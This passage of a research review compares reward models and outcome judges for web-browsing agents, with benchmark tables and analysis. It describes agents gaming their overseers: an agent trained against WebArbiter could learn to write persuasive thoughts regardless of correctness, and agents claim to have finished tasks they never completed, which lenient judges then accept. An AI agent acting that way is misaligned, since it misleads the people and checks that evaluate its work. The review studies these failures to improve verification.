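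A likelier explanation is that WebRewardBench resembles Web-Shepherd's training data in ways that WebPRMBench doesn't. In both WebRewardBench and the training data, a language model wrote the thought for each right action afterwards. In the *WebArena* part of WebPRMBench, most of these thoughts presumably come from the agent that took the action, so a reward model that had learned to recognise explanations written in hindsight could not use that clue there.

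WebPRMBench also takes its wrong actions from a wider range of models, some of them stronger, whereas GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL supplied wrong actions for both the training data and WebRewardBench. The mistakes in WebPRMBench may be more plausible, or just different in style.

Neither paper tests these explanations. Scoring Web-Shepherd on both sets of *WebArena* steps with the thoughts removed would be an easy first test. The cause could also be technical, such as a difference in how the accessibility tree is formatted in the two tests, which the *Mind2Web* comparison would not reveal.

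Whatever the cause, Web-Shepherd-8B seems to transfer poorly. Kim and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-8B, which Peng and colleagues tested with only a prompt. Qwen3-8B scored 50.7% on WebArena, 56.7% on AssistantBench and 38.2% on WorkArena, ahead of Web-Shepherd-8B on all three. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two models received different prompts and Qwen3-8B compared actions in pairs. But these results show no sign that training on web preferences helped Web-Shepherd-8B on unseen sites.

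### What reinforcement learning adds on familiar sites

Zhang and colleagues' partial versions of WebArbiter give the most informative results about transfer. All start from Qwen2.5-7B and use the same *Mind2Web* pairs. The table shows their best-of-five accuracy. In it, "Criteria" means the model must state what a good action should achieve before comparing the candidates.

| Training | *Mind2Web* | *WebArena* | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
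|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 37.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with criteria | 88.0% | 46.3% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Distillation without criteria, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 44.6% |
| Distillation with criteria, no reinforcement learning | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| Distillation with criteria, then reinforcement learning (WebArbiter-7B) | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% |

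Reinforcement learning alone helped on *Mind2Web* but hurt on *WebArena* and lowered accuracy on AssistantBench by 20 points. The shortcuts in the training pairs probably contributed to the declines, since the model is rewarded for using any clue that predicts the label.

Compared with reinforcement learning alone, requiring criteria added 10.5 points on WebArena, and distillation without criteria added 5.7. Using both added 32.9 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects. WorkArena shows the same pattern, with gains of 13.9, 6.7 and 32.3 points. Distillation therefore seems to help much more when the good arguments the model learns to imitate begin by stating what matters for the decision. Some of the percentages for the partial versions don't correspond to whole numbers of test steps, so small differences between them mean little.

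The version of WebArbiter with distillation and criteria but no reinforcement learning is almost as accurate on *WebArena* as on *Mind2Web*. Reinforcement learning then raises accuracy by 26 points on *Mind2Web*, 15 on WorkArena and 7 on *WebArena*. Most of the accuracy gap between *Mind2Web* and *WebArena* therefore appears at this stage, although accuracy on unseen sites also improves.

The second stage uses more pairs and a different method, but the additional pairs alone don't explain the gains. When Zhang and colleagues continued training the distilled model on the full data only to name the better action, it scored 61.2% on *Mind2Web* and 52.7% on *WebArena*, both lower than after distillation alone.

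The version in the table with the best *Mind2Web* score, 94.3%, scores 27 points lower than WebArbiter-7B on *WebArena*. Developers who chose between the two by accuracy on familiar data would pick the model that does worse on new websites.

### How close prompted models come

In September 2026, Peng and colleagues published scores for SurfPRM and several newer prompted models, excluding *Mind2Web*. The table gives best-of-five accuracy. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, weights each of the 443 steps equally.

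| Model | *WebArena* | AssistantBench | WorkArena | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 68% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, prompted | 71.1% | 60.0% | 66.5% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, prompted | 68.7% | 73.3% | 64.2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 71.6% | 63.3% | 58.5% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 69.7% | 66.7% | 55.7% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on 10,000 WebArbiter pairs | 68.2% | 73.3% | 52.4% | 61% |
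| Qwen3.5-9B trained on SurfPRM's pairs | 70.7% | 73.3% | 60.9% | 66% |

The prompted models had no special training for judging web actions, yet they match the SurfPRM model and come within a few points of WebArbiter-7B's 70%. With 443 steps, each overall score has a margin of error of about four points, so the test can't reliably rank the leading models. The comparison also leaves out stronger candidates, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer OpenAI model that wrote SurfPRM's training arguments.

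Training still helps small models. Training on SurfPRM's pairs raised the published average, which weights the three benchmarks equally, by 12 to 14 points for five of the six Qwen models. The strongest, Qwen3.5-9B, gained only 4 points, and on *WebArena* it got only two more of the 201 steps right. Training on WebArbiter's pairs slightly lowered this model's accuracy over all steps. If stronger models continue to gain less from training, the main advantage of a specially trained reward model will be its low cost rather than its accuracy.

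On *WebArena*, every model in the table scores between 68% and 72%, although they differ greatly in size and training. The same steps may be difficult for all of them. Or some of the "wrong" actions may work, which would limit how high a model can score. Reviewers filtered the test for such cases. Peng and colleagues found valid actions among the supposedly wrong ones, but they audited only training pairs. A similar audit of the *WebArena* steps that most models get wrong would show which explanation is right.

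Repeating a test can also give a different result. Zhang and colleagues report 15.4% on *WebArena* for a prompted Qwen2.5-3B, while Peng and colleagues report 35.8% for it. One difference between the tests is that Peng and colleagues remove the candidates' thoughts from the reward model's input, though the two papers' results for Qwen2.5-7B are within two points of each other.

### Ranking actions by their predicted results

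*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, also from September 2026, measures how much a ranker gains from using a world model, which predicts the page each action would lead to.

The usual way to train a world model is to make it reproduce the next page in a fixed format, such as the full accessibility tree. Most of that text is the same whichever action the agent takes. The paper instead rewards descriptions that tell the results of different actions apart:

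1. The researchers collected recorded attempts on *WebArena*'s sites and merged the pages that recurred. This gave 7,730 pages on which agents had tried more than one action, with a known result for each.
2. The world model describes the result of one of these actions.
3. A judge, Qwen3-32B, reads only this description and two real pages. One is the true result, and the other followed from a different action.
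4. The world model earns a reward if the judge picks the true result. It also earns a smaller reward for correct formatting.

For a click on the sponsored chair, the description "a page from the furniture shop" would also fit the page that follows ticking "free delivery", so it would earn nothing unless the judge guessed correctly. "A product page for a white chair at $210" would identify the result. On held-out pages, the judge picked correctly 80.8% of the time. When the same base model had learned from the same data to write out the full accessibility tree instead, the judge was right only 47.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

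The next table shows how the predictions changed best-of-five accuracy on WebPRMBench. The ranker is Qwen2.5-7B, either untrained or trained on preference pairs to name the better action. WebWorld-8B is an existing world model that writes out the next page in a fixed format.

| Ranker and predictions | *Mind2Web* | *WebArena* | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no prediction | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.8% |
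| Untrained, WebWorld-8B | 44.7% | 55.2% | 60.0% | 46.2% |
| Untrained, new world model | 48.8% | 51.2% | 66.7% | 51.9% |
| Trained, no prediction | 60.9% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% |
| Trained, WebWorld-8B | 73.2% | 65.6% | 67.4% | 64.3% |
| Trained, new world model | 89.4% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 62.3% |

The new world model learned from WebArena's sites, so WebArena doesn't test transfer here, and WorkArena is the better guide. Predictions from the new world model raised accuracy on WorkArena by 16 points for the untrained ranker and 9 for the trained one. This fits the theoretical argument that rewards transfer better when they are based on the state an agent reaches rather than the click that led there. The new training method's advantage is less certain on unseen sites, because the trained ranker did slightly better on WorkArena with WebWorld-8B's predictions than with the new model's.

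The trained ranker's 28-point gain on *Mind2Web* is the largest. The untrained ranker gained only 10 points there from the same predictions. Some of the difference may come from patterns in the training pairs that the predictions make easier to learn, such as an empty or odd description whenever an action refers to a missing element.

### What a fixed set of candidates leaves out

A ranking test always includes a correct action, but an agent in use may propose five actions that are all bad. The tests also follow successful attempts, so they give little evidence of how well the model ranks actions on pages that an agent reaches by mistake, such as a basket with two chairs when the user wanted one. Every error counts equally, whether the model ranks a useless scroll or an order for the wrong chair above the correct action.

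Some newer tests label the steps that agents took. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), published in October, uses two of them. CUARewardBench marks key good and bad actions by seven agents in desktop software, and CUAStepBench labels every step of attempts in 177 applications. The reward model must judge whether each step was good, so it can't do well by only picking the best of several poor steps. But both tests cover computer use in general, and neither is designed to measure transfer to unseen websites.

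Ranking accuracy also has to lead to better behaviour. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a different benchmark from *AgentRewardBench*, compared five prompted models' ranking accuracy with how well they guided an agent's search on 100 VisualWebArena tasks. It presents the two as correlated, but with only five models, one or two could account for most of any correlation.

The most serious limitation of ranking tests is that the wrong actions come from models that were not trained to score well with the reward model. In the GitLab status example, WebArbiter chose an action with the wrong element number because the accompanying thought described the right button. In a ranking test, that mistake counts as one wrong step. An agent trained with WebArbiter would be rewarded for the same mistake, and could learn to write persuasive thoughts whether or not its clicks were correct.

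## Experiments where the model picks the agent's next action

In guided search, the software carries out the reward model's chosen action on a working website, and the agent continues from the result. Researchers then count how many tasks the agent completes, which is closer to what users care about than ranking accuracy is.

### One step of guided search

The main experiments use best-of-five selection. Suppose the chair agent has searched for office chairs and ticked "black". The software samples five actions from the policy on this page. Two might be ticking "free delivery", and the other three might be sorting by price, scrolling down, and clicking on the sponsored chair.

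Web-Shepherd scores each proposed action against its checklist, and the software takes the one with the highest score. For example, if ticking the filter scores 0.48 and the other proposals score less, the software ticks the filter. WebArbiter and SurfPRM compare proposals instead of scoring them, so the software runs a knockout tournament in which a proposal may have to win three times. If the model gets 88% of comparisons right and its errors are independent, the only good proposal would win three rounds 68% of the time.

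The reward model can't supply a good action that the policy didn't propose. Picking one of the five proposed actions at random would work as well, on average, as sampling the policy once. The reward model therefore helps only if it tends to score the policy's better proposals higher.

### Results on WebArena-Lite

Kim et al. ran this experiment on WebArena-Lite, and Zhang et al. and Peng et al. followed the same procedure with their own reward models. All three teams used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as policies, which keeps their results comparable, though both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The reward models were trained on *Mind2Web*'s websites, which include none of the five WebArena-Lite sites.

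The first table gives success rates with GPT-4o as the policy. "CMS" is the shop's content management system, and "Reddit" is the forum. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Who picks the action | Shopping | CMS | Reddit | GitLab | Map | Average over sites | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (unguided) | 23.9% | 31.4% | 28.6% | 56.3% | 19.4% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
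| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 26.7% | 37.1% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.0% | 32.3% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 30.4% | 42.9% | 47.6% | 46.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% | 39.4% |
| WebArbiter-7B | 44.4% | 42.9% | 52.6% | 56.7% | 38.5% | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on 10,000 WebArbiter pairs | 34.8% | 30.6% | 45.8% | 44.1% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 37.4% |
| SurfPRM (Qwen3.5-9B) | 47.8% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 41.2% | 29.0% | 46.1% | 45.6% |

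With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the results were:

| Who picks the action | Shopping | CMS | Reddit | GitLab | Map | Average over sites | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (unguided) | 21.7% | 22.9% | 19.0% | 34.4% | 19.4% | 23.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 24.4% | 22.9% | 26.3% | 33.3% | 15.4% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 26.1% | 45.7% | 23.8% | 40.6% | 35.5% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
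| WebArbiter-7B | 37.8% | 42.9% | 36.8% | 46.7% | 38.5% | 40.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on 10,000 WebArbiter pairs | 34.8% | 38.9% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 19.4% | 32.9% | 33.3% |
| SurfPRM (Qwen3.5-9B) | 37.0% | 30.6% | 50.0% | 38.2% | 25.8% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

Every trained reward model raised the average for both policies. The average over sites and the average over tasks differ by at most 1.3 points, although the first gives the forum's 21 tasks as much weight as the shop's 46.

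The papers seem to have used different sets of tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which fits Kim and colleagues' percentages. WebArbiter's percentages fit 155 tasks. Its 52.6% on Reddit, for example, is 10 successes out of 19, and no number of successes out of 21 gives that figure. SurfPRM's percentages fit 171 tasks, six more than the benchmark contains. WebArbiter and SurfPRM both copied the unguided and Web-Shepherd results instead of rerunning them.

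The missing tasks can't account for WebArbiter's gain over the unguided agent. Even if the agent guided by WebArbiter had failed all ten, it would have completed 72 of 165 tasks (43.6%), compared with 52 for the unguided agent. WebArbiter's lead over Web-Shepherd is less certain. With GPT-4o as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Kim and colleagues measured a success rate of 26.7%, while Zhang and colleagues measured about 32%. That difference of nearly 6 points is almost as large as WebArbiter's 7-point lead.

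The gains are also uncertain because each success rate is measured on 165 tasks. The standard error is about 4 points for a single success rate and about 5 for the difference between two independent runs. WebArbiter's 15-point gain with GPT-4o is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Web-Shepherd's 8-point gain with the same policy is only one and a half standard errors, though its 11-point gain with GPT-4o-mini makes a real effect more likely.

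Kim and colleagues also tested Web-Shepherd's written feedback instead of its ranking. Whenever an action scored lower than the previous one, GPT-4o-mini used the feedback to revise the action. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 23.6% to 27.9%. That is seven more tasks, compared with 18 more from best-of-five selection.

### The fall on GitLab

With GPT-4o as the policy, SurfPRM lowered the success rate on GitLab from 56.3% to 41.2%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because code-hosting pages differ too much from the consumer websites in the training data.

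The fall is from 18 successes in 32 tasks to 14 in 34. The standard error of the difference in success rate is about 12 percentage points, so chance alone could explain it. However, Web-Shepherd, the prompted GPT-4o-mini and the model trained on 10,000 WebArbiter pairs all did worse than the unguided agent on GitLab too. These comparisons all use the same unguided run, which might have been lucky. But the unguided GPT-4o agent in *WebOperator* had almost the same success rate on GitLab, with 17 of 30, so some of the fall is probably real.

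Unfamiliar pages can't fully explain SurfPRM's result on GitLab. WebArbiter was trained on the same websites as SurfPRM and held level there, at 56.7%. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, SurfPRM's success rate on GitLab was slightly higher than the unguided agent's. GPT-4o performs best on GitLab, so a reward model with a consistent wrong preference has more good proposals to reject there.

Zhang and colleagues describe such a preference in Web-Shepherd. In one task, the agent had to find a particular merge request (a proposed change to the code) and reply to its author. Web-Shepherd favoured opening an arbitrary request from the list, because that seemed to complete the checklist item about reviewing a merge request. WebArbiter favoured searching for the right one first. But SurfPRM uses no checklist, so its fall must have another cause.

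### Better rankers that guide less well

The search results conflict with the ranking tests. The next table compares each model's best-of-five accuracy on WebPRMBench's *WebArena* steps with its gain in search, averaged over sites.

| Who picks the action | Ranking accuracy | Search gain with GPT-4o-mini | Search gain with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 56.7% | +1.0 points | +1.1 points |
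| Web-Shepherd-8B | 43.9% | +10.9 points | +8.8 points |
| WebArbiter-7B | 68.7% | +17.0 points | +15.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on 10,000 WebArbiter pairs | 68.2% | +9.4 points | +6.3 points |
| SurfPRM (Qwen3.5-9B) | 70.7% | +12.8 points | +14.2 points |

GPT-4o-mini ranks actions more accurately than Web-Shepherd-8B but helps much less in search. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since on the same 165 tasks in Kim and colleagues' experiments, Web-Shepherd led to 17 more successes than GPT-4o-mini with one policy and 21 more with the other. The last three models in the table have nearly equal ranking accuracy, but their gains with GPT-4o range from 6 to 15 points. Noise could account for much of that spread.

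Tied scores are one possible explanation. They were probably common when prompted judges rated each action separately on WebRewardBench. Picking at random among tied actions would be no better than sampling the policy once, so the judge would add little.

But ties alone shouldn't make an agent worse, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.8% when it judged its own actions without a checklist. Ties could lower the success rate if the software removed duplicate actions first. If the policy proposes the filter four times and the sponsored chair once, a random pick from the five proposals chooses the filter 80% of the time, but a random pick from the two distinct actions chooses it only 50% of the time. Ties also can't easily explain Zhang and colleagues' result. Their GPT-4o-mini judge presumably compared actions in pairs, as WebArbiter did, and it still gained only about one point.

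A more plausible explanation is that the candidates differ. WebPRMBench's wrong actions come from ten models, while all five proposals in search come from one policy. Some of Web-Shepherd's training examples were rejected actions by GPT-4o-mini, so it was trained on some of that policy's mistakes. If it also learned to rely on the style of the candidates' thoughts, that could lower its accuracy on WebPRMBench but would matter little in search, where one model writes all five. Researchers could test this by having people label the proposals from a search and measuring both judges' accuracy on them.

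The judges' errors may also differ in how much damage they do, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. In search, the agent can recover from a useless scroll, but it can't take back an order, and a wrong final answer ends the attempt. A judge could therefore rank poorly overall and still guide the agent well if it got the decisive steps right.

Repeated errors also matter, because an agent that stays on the same page faces nearly the same choice again. A judge with a consistent wrong preference can trap it there, while one with more random errors may let it escape. Kim and colleagues list unnecessary repetition among Web-Shepherd's common errors. When they plotted its scores for 30 successful and 30 failed attempts, the scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures, which suggests that many failing agents were stuck. Testing these explanations would require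 labels for the individual steps of each search.

### New tasks, new sites and new kinds of site

An April 2025 experiment on *Mind2Web* separates the three kinds of transfer, which WebArena-Lite doesn't do. In *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built GuidNav, a system for phones and websites. Its policy proposes three actions, and a reward model based on CogVLM2, an open model that reads images and text, picks one.

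The reward model learned from individual actions labeled right or wrong, not from preference pairs. Human actions counted as right, and a model's action counted as right if it matched the recorded one. The results are therefore evidence about using a learned reward to guide an agent, but not about learning that reward from preferences.

The table shows the share of steps where both the element and the operation were correct, on 80 tasks in each group. "Best possible" is the share a perfect judge would get by picking from the three proposals.

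| Group | Unguided | Guided | Gain | Best possible | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 43.2% | 44.5% | +1.3 points | 54.5% | 12% |
| New sites | 50.7% | 54.8% | +4.1 points | 66.5% | 26% |
| New kinds of site | 47.6% | 47.9% | +0.3 points | 60.3% | 2% |

The reward model helped most on new sites and hardly at all on new kinds of site, where transfer was expected to be hardest. It is less clear why it helped more on new sites than on new tasks on familiar sites. One possible reason is that the policy's proposals left more room for improvement on new sites, but with only 80 tasks per group, the order of the gains could easily be due to chance.

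These steps come from saved pages, so a bad choice doesn't affect the steps that follow. The same researchers also ran 120 tasks on simulated Android phones, where guidance raised the success rate from 40.3% to 58.1%. On recorded phone screens, it had raised accuracy per step by only 4.6 points. Small gains per step can add up over a task. For example, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 92% would increase the chance of ten correct steps in a row from 35% to 43%. But the phone tasks came from the same four categories as the training data, so they are weak evidence of transfer.

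### Searching several steps ahead

Best-of-five selection discards the rejected proposals after each step. *WebOperator* keeps them in a search tree, so the agent can return to an earlier page and try one of them. If the free-delivery filter hid every black chair, the agent could go back and sort by price instead.

Going back is difficult on a live site. The software opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest earlier page it can reach by URL, and repeats any remaining actions. Before each action, it checks the relevant part of the page against its record and abandons the attempt if they don't match. When the software detects a request that changes data on the site, such as placing an order, it discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree. A simpler rule flags buttons that might have such effects before an action runs, but only about 37% of flagged actions changed anything lasting.

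With GPT-4o and a limit of 20 steps, the system completed 54.6% of *WebArena*'s 812 tasks. It went back at least once in about 40% of those successes. GPT-4o also served as the judge, using a checklist and Web-Shepherd's scoring formula, but it had not been trained as a reward model.

The next table shows the results on 155 WebArena-Lite tasks as the researchers added each part. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

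| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 74 | 47.7% |
| Added: a list of feasible actions and checks for invalid ones | 83 | 53.5% |
| Added: several proposals per step | 82 | 52.9% |
| Added: merging duplicates and varying the prompt | 85 | 54.8% |
| Added: basic tree search | 80 | 51.6% |
| Added: handling of irreversible actions and faster ways back | 80 | 51.6% |
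| Added: rules for when to try each type of action | 91 | 58.7% |
| Added: testing the way back in a second tab | 93 | 60.0% |

Choosing among several proposals didn't help, although the agent had to generate almost three times as many actions. Basic tree search didn't help either. The agent completed nine more tasks with the feasibility rules and checks, which reject actions such as clicking a disabled button or a nonexistent element. Part of a trained reward model's gain may come from rejecting the same actions, which ordinary code can do with much less computation.

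The unguided GPT-4o agent in the first row did slightly better than the best guided GPT-4o agent in the first table, apparently on the same number of tasks per site. Compared with Kim and colleagues' unguided agent, it was about equal on GitLab and CMS but far ahead on the map (54% against 19%), Reddit (58% against 29%) and shopping (47% against 24%). WebArbiter produced its largest gains with GPT-4o on those same three sites. Much of those gains may have come from making up for weaknesses in the original agent that better prompts or page descriptions would also fix.

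The later rows don't show how the system would do on unfamiliar websites, because its varied prompts include examples from past attempts on *WebArena*'s own sites.

### Would stronger policies still benefit?

SurfPRM's experiments date from September 2026 but use GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so none of these results shows whether the gain holds with a current policy model. Moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o reduced the gain for three of the four trained reward models and increased it for the fourth, SurfPRM, but all four changes are within the noise.

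A stronger policy may gain less from a reward model because it makes fewer mistakes to catch, and those that remain are probably harder for a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters to recognise. In *WebOperator*, choosing among the proposals of an agent that was already strong without guidance did not improve its performance. However, the judge was a prompted model, and a trained reward model might do better with the same agent.

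A convincing test would use a current policy with checks for invalid actions already in place. It would compare the reward model's picks with random picks from the same five proposals and with the policy's own choice among them. Running each version several times on the same tasks would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

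## Checks of model verdicts on finished tasks against human judgement

The search experiments used *WebArena*'s hand-written checks to count completed tasks. Most live websites have no such checks, so a model has to judge from the record of an attempt whether the agent finished the task. Researchers test these verdicts by comparing them with people's labels for the same attempts, as Lù and colleagues did in *AgentRewardBench*.

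Later tests cover newer models, more kinds of software, and models trained specifically as judges. Most of the judges are prompted models, and the trained ones learned from labels of success or failure, not from preference pairs.

These judges' errors are still relevant to preference-trained reward models, which read much the same record of instructions, thoughts, actions and pages. If no page shows whether the shop received the order, training on preferences can't supply that information. In the GitLab status example, a persuasive thought also misled WebArbiter, which was trained on preferences. The errors are less relevant to models that rate single steps, because most of those ratings come before the agent claims to have finished.

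### Why accepted failures do more harm

A judge can err by accepting a failure, called a false success, or by rejecting a success. Suppose that early in training an agent buys the right chair in only 100 of 1,000 attempts. A judge that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures would reward 90 correct purchases and 90 failures. A stricter judge that accepts 70% of successes and 1% of failures would reward 70 correct purchases and 9 failures. The stricter judge gives a much cleaner training signal, even though it would be less accurate (84.5% against 90%) on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

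A developer can make up for rejected successes by running more attempts, but accepted failures then grow in the same proportion. For this reason, *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, puts the reliability of verdicts ahead of the number of usable attempts. Wrong rejections also do some harm, since reinforcement learning makes low-reward actions less likely. The team therefore measured both the share of acceptances and the share of rejections that were correct.

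### How well people agree

Human labels also contain errors, which limit how accurate any judge can appear. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people independently labeled each of 1,128 attempts, and any two of them agreed 83.3% of the time. Each annotator was therefore right about 91% of the time if they erred independently and equally often, or less if they tended to make the same mistakes. Senior reviewers settled the disagreements, so the final labels should be more accurate than one person's.

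In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave web tasks to outside annotators, whose verdicts agreed with the model's 79.6% of the time. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked a list of requirements for each attempt, and agreement ranged from 89.2% to 98.6% across three agents. The highest figure is less impressive than it looks because the published statistics imply that about 95% of that agent's attempts shared a single verdict.

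Standards also differ between teams. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 attempts that *AgentRewardBench*'s annotators had labelled successful, and rejected 8. In one rejected attempt, the agent chose an item pictured with a mobile screenshot, although the task asked for one with a desktop screenshot.

### Two earlier steps

In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and had people label every attempt. They found that an earlier judge, from the WebVoyager benchmark, often marked failed attempts as successful because it relied on invented claims in the agent's final answer.

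WebJudge doesn't see the agent's final answer. It lists the task's key requirements, picks the relevant screenshots, and uses them and the agent's actions to decide whether the task was completed. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, it agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge. Withholding the answer keeps it from misleading the judge, which is sensible when success shows on the page. It is less suitable when the user asked a question, because the answer is then what the user wanted.

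*CUARewardBench* tested open models on 272 attempts at desktop tasks, and the most accurate single judge was right 82.0% of the time. The team then combined three judging runs, using two models and two prompts, and kept a verdict only if all three agreed. The published rates imply that this gave 178 verdicts, 163 of them right, and left 94 attempts undecided. A developer could leave the undecided attempts out of training, but the team acknowledges that they may include the most useful ones.

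### OSReward: 27 judges on four platforms

Sun and colleagues published the broadest test in July 2026. After discarding flawed recordings, they had 1,019 labelled attempts on websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. The agents came from four model families, and some attempts ran to 100 steps. People labelled 440 attempts as successes and 579 as failures. A guessed answer counted as a failure even if it was correct, and the judges' prompt contained the same rule.

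Each of the 27 judges received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The researchers also selected a hard subset of 284 attempts, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. They deliberately raised the share of failures in this subset to about 70%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Hard subset: accuracy | Hard subset: successes accepted | Hard subset: failures accepted |
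|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 11.1% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 12.2% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 7.8% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 31.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 53.7% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was about as accurate on the full set as a single annotator. On the hard subset, it judged 198 of 284 attempts correctly, the same number as a judge that rejected every attempt. It distinguished successes from failures to some extent, but half of the 120 attempts it accepted were failures. The researchers chose this subset for its difficulty, so it can show how judges fail, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

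Most model judges were too lenient. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, and this accounted for two thirds of all errors. Accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes by about three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest judges.

Combining judges helped little because they tended to misjudge the same attempts. A majority vote of the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone.

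Longer attempts were harder to judge. Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's own checks and found that the share of failed attempts the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37% once attempts passed 16 steps. They suggest that the last five screenshots aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete. However, showing judges up to 16 screenshots produced no consistent improvement on OSReward, so the number of screenshots is probably not the whole explanation.

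### How a confident closing claim passes

Suppose the agent puts the chair in the cart, stops, and writes, "I have ordered the black chair with free delivery." The last screenshot shows the cart and a checkout button, with no sign that the order failed. The judge has to notice that a confirmation page is missing, even though the agent claims to have placed the order.

The same thing happens in one of Sun and colleagues' examples, where the task required the agent to run a command that reports the state of a code project. The agent never ran the command and the terminal showed no output from it, but judges accepted the attempt because of the agent's account of its work.

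To see what judges relied on, the researchers changed one part of the input at a time. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and by much more on websites. Varying which screenshots the judge received, or removing the marks that showed where the agent clicked, changed only 5 to 7% of verdicts, while rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6 to 9%.

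Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's account far more than on the screen, and that this explains their leniency. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one test removed all the text while the others left several screenshots in place. The fall in accuracy without the text also shows that the text is useful. On a website, for example, it records what the agent typed on pages that the judge never sees.

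Removing the agent's reasoning and keeping its actions changed 11.6% of verdicts but lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. A developer might therefore give the judge the agent's actions without its commentary. A more direct test of the explanation would delete only the closing claim and count how many false successes the judge still accepts.

It is usually easy to find where an agent claims success or admits failure. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a program that searched for set phrases agreed with a person about which of the two the agent had done in 91.5% of 200 failed attempts. The sample left out attempts that the program classed as ambiguous, so agreement would probably be lower if they were included.

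### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published a more optimistic result in April 2026. Their Universal Verifier is a prompted system that breaks the verdict into smaller questions:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, each worth some points. It doesn't see the attempt at this stage, so it can't fit the criteria to what the agent did.
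2. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion and keeps the best few for each. Evidence from the middle of a long attempt can therefore survive.
3. It scores the criteria from the agent's text alone, then again with the chosen screenshots. If the agent's claims conflict with the screenshots, the screenshots take precedence.
4. It looks for side effects, such as a warranty that the user didn't request.
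5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The criteria must not overlap. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of the singer with the longest surname across two bands, and it picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice, but not again for reporting Timberlake's net worth. The criteria must also stick to the request. For a task about concerts and songs, an earlier version of the criteria required ticket prices and links that the user never mentioned. An attempt that failed under that version passed under the improved one. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the system's gain in agreement with people to better criteria.

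The system reports a process score, which is the share of available points the agent earned over the whole attempt rather than at each step, and an outcome, which is success or failure. If the agent does everything right but the shop's checkout breaks, the process score can be perfect while the outcome is a failure. Separating the two could stop training from penalizing an agent for a broken website. However, people agree less about process than about outcome. Two annotators gave the same process verdict 72.8% of the time.

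The next table shows outcome errors on two sets of web attempts. The researchers labelled the 140 attempts in the first set. Annotators from the company Browserbase labelled the 106 attempts in the second set, whose tasks came from Xue and colleagues' benchmark.

| Judge and model | First set: failures accepted | First set: successes rejected | Second set: failures accepted | Second set: successes rejected |
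|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier accepted the fewest failures on both sets, but it also rejected nearly a third of the successes.

### Do the test sets explain the difference?

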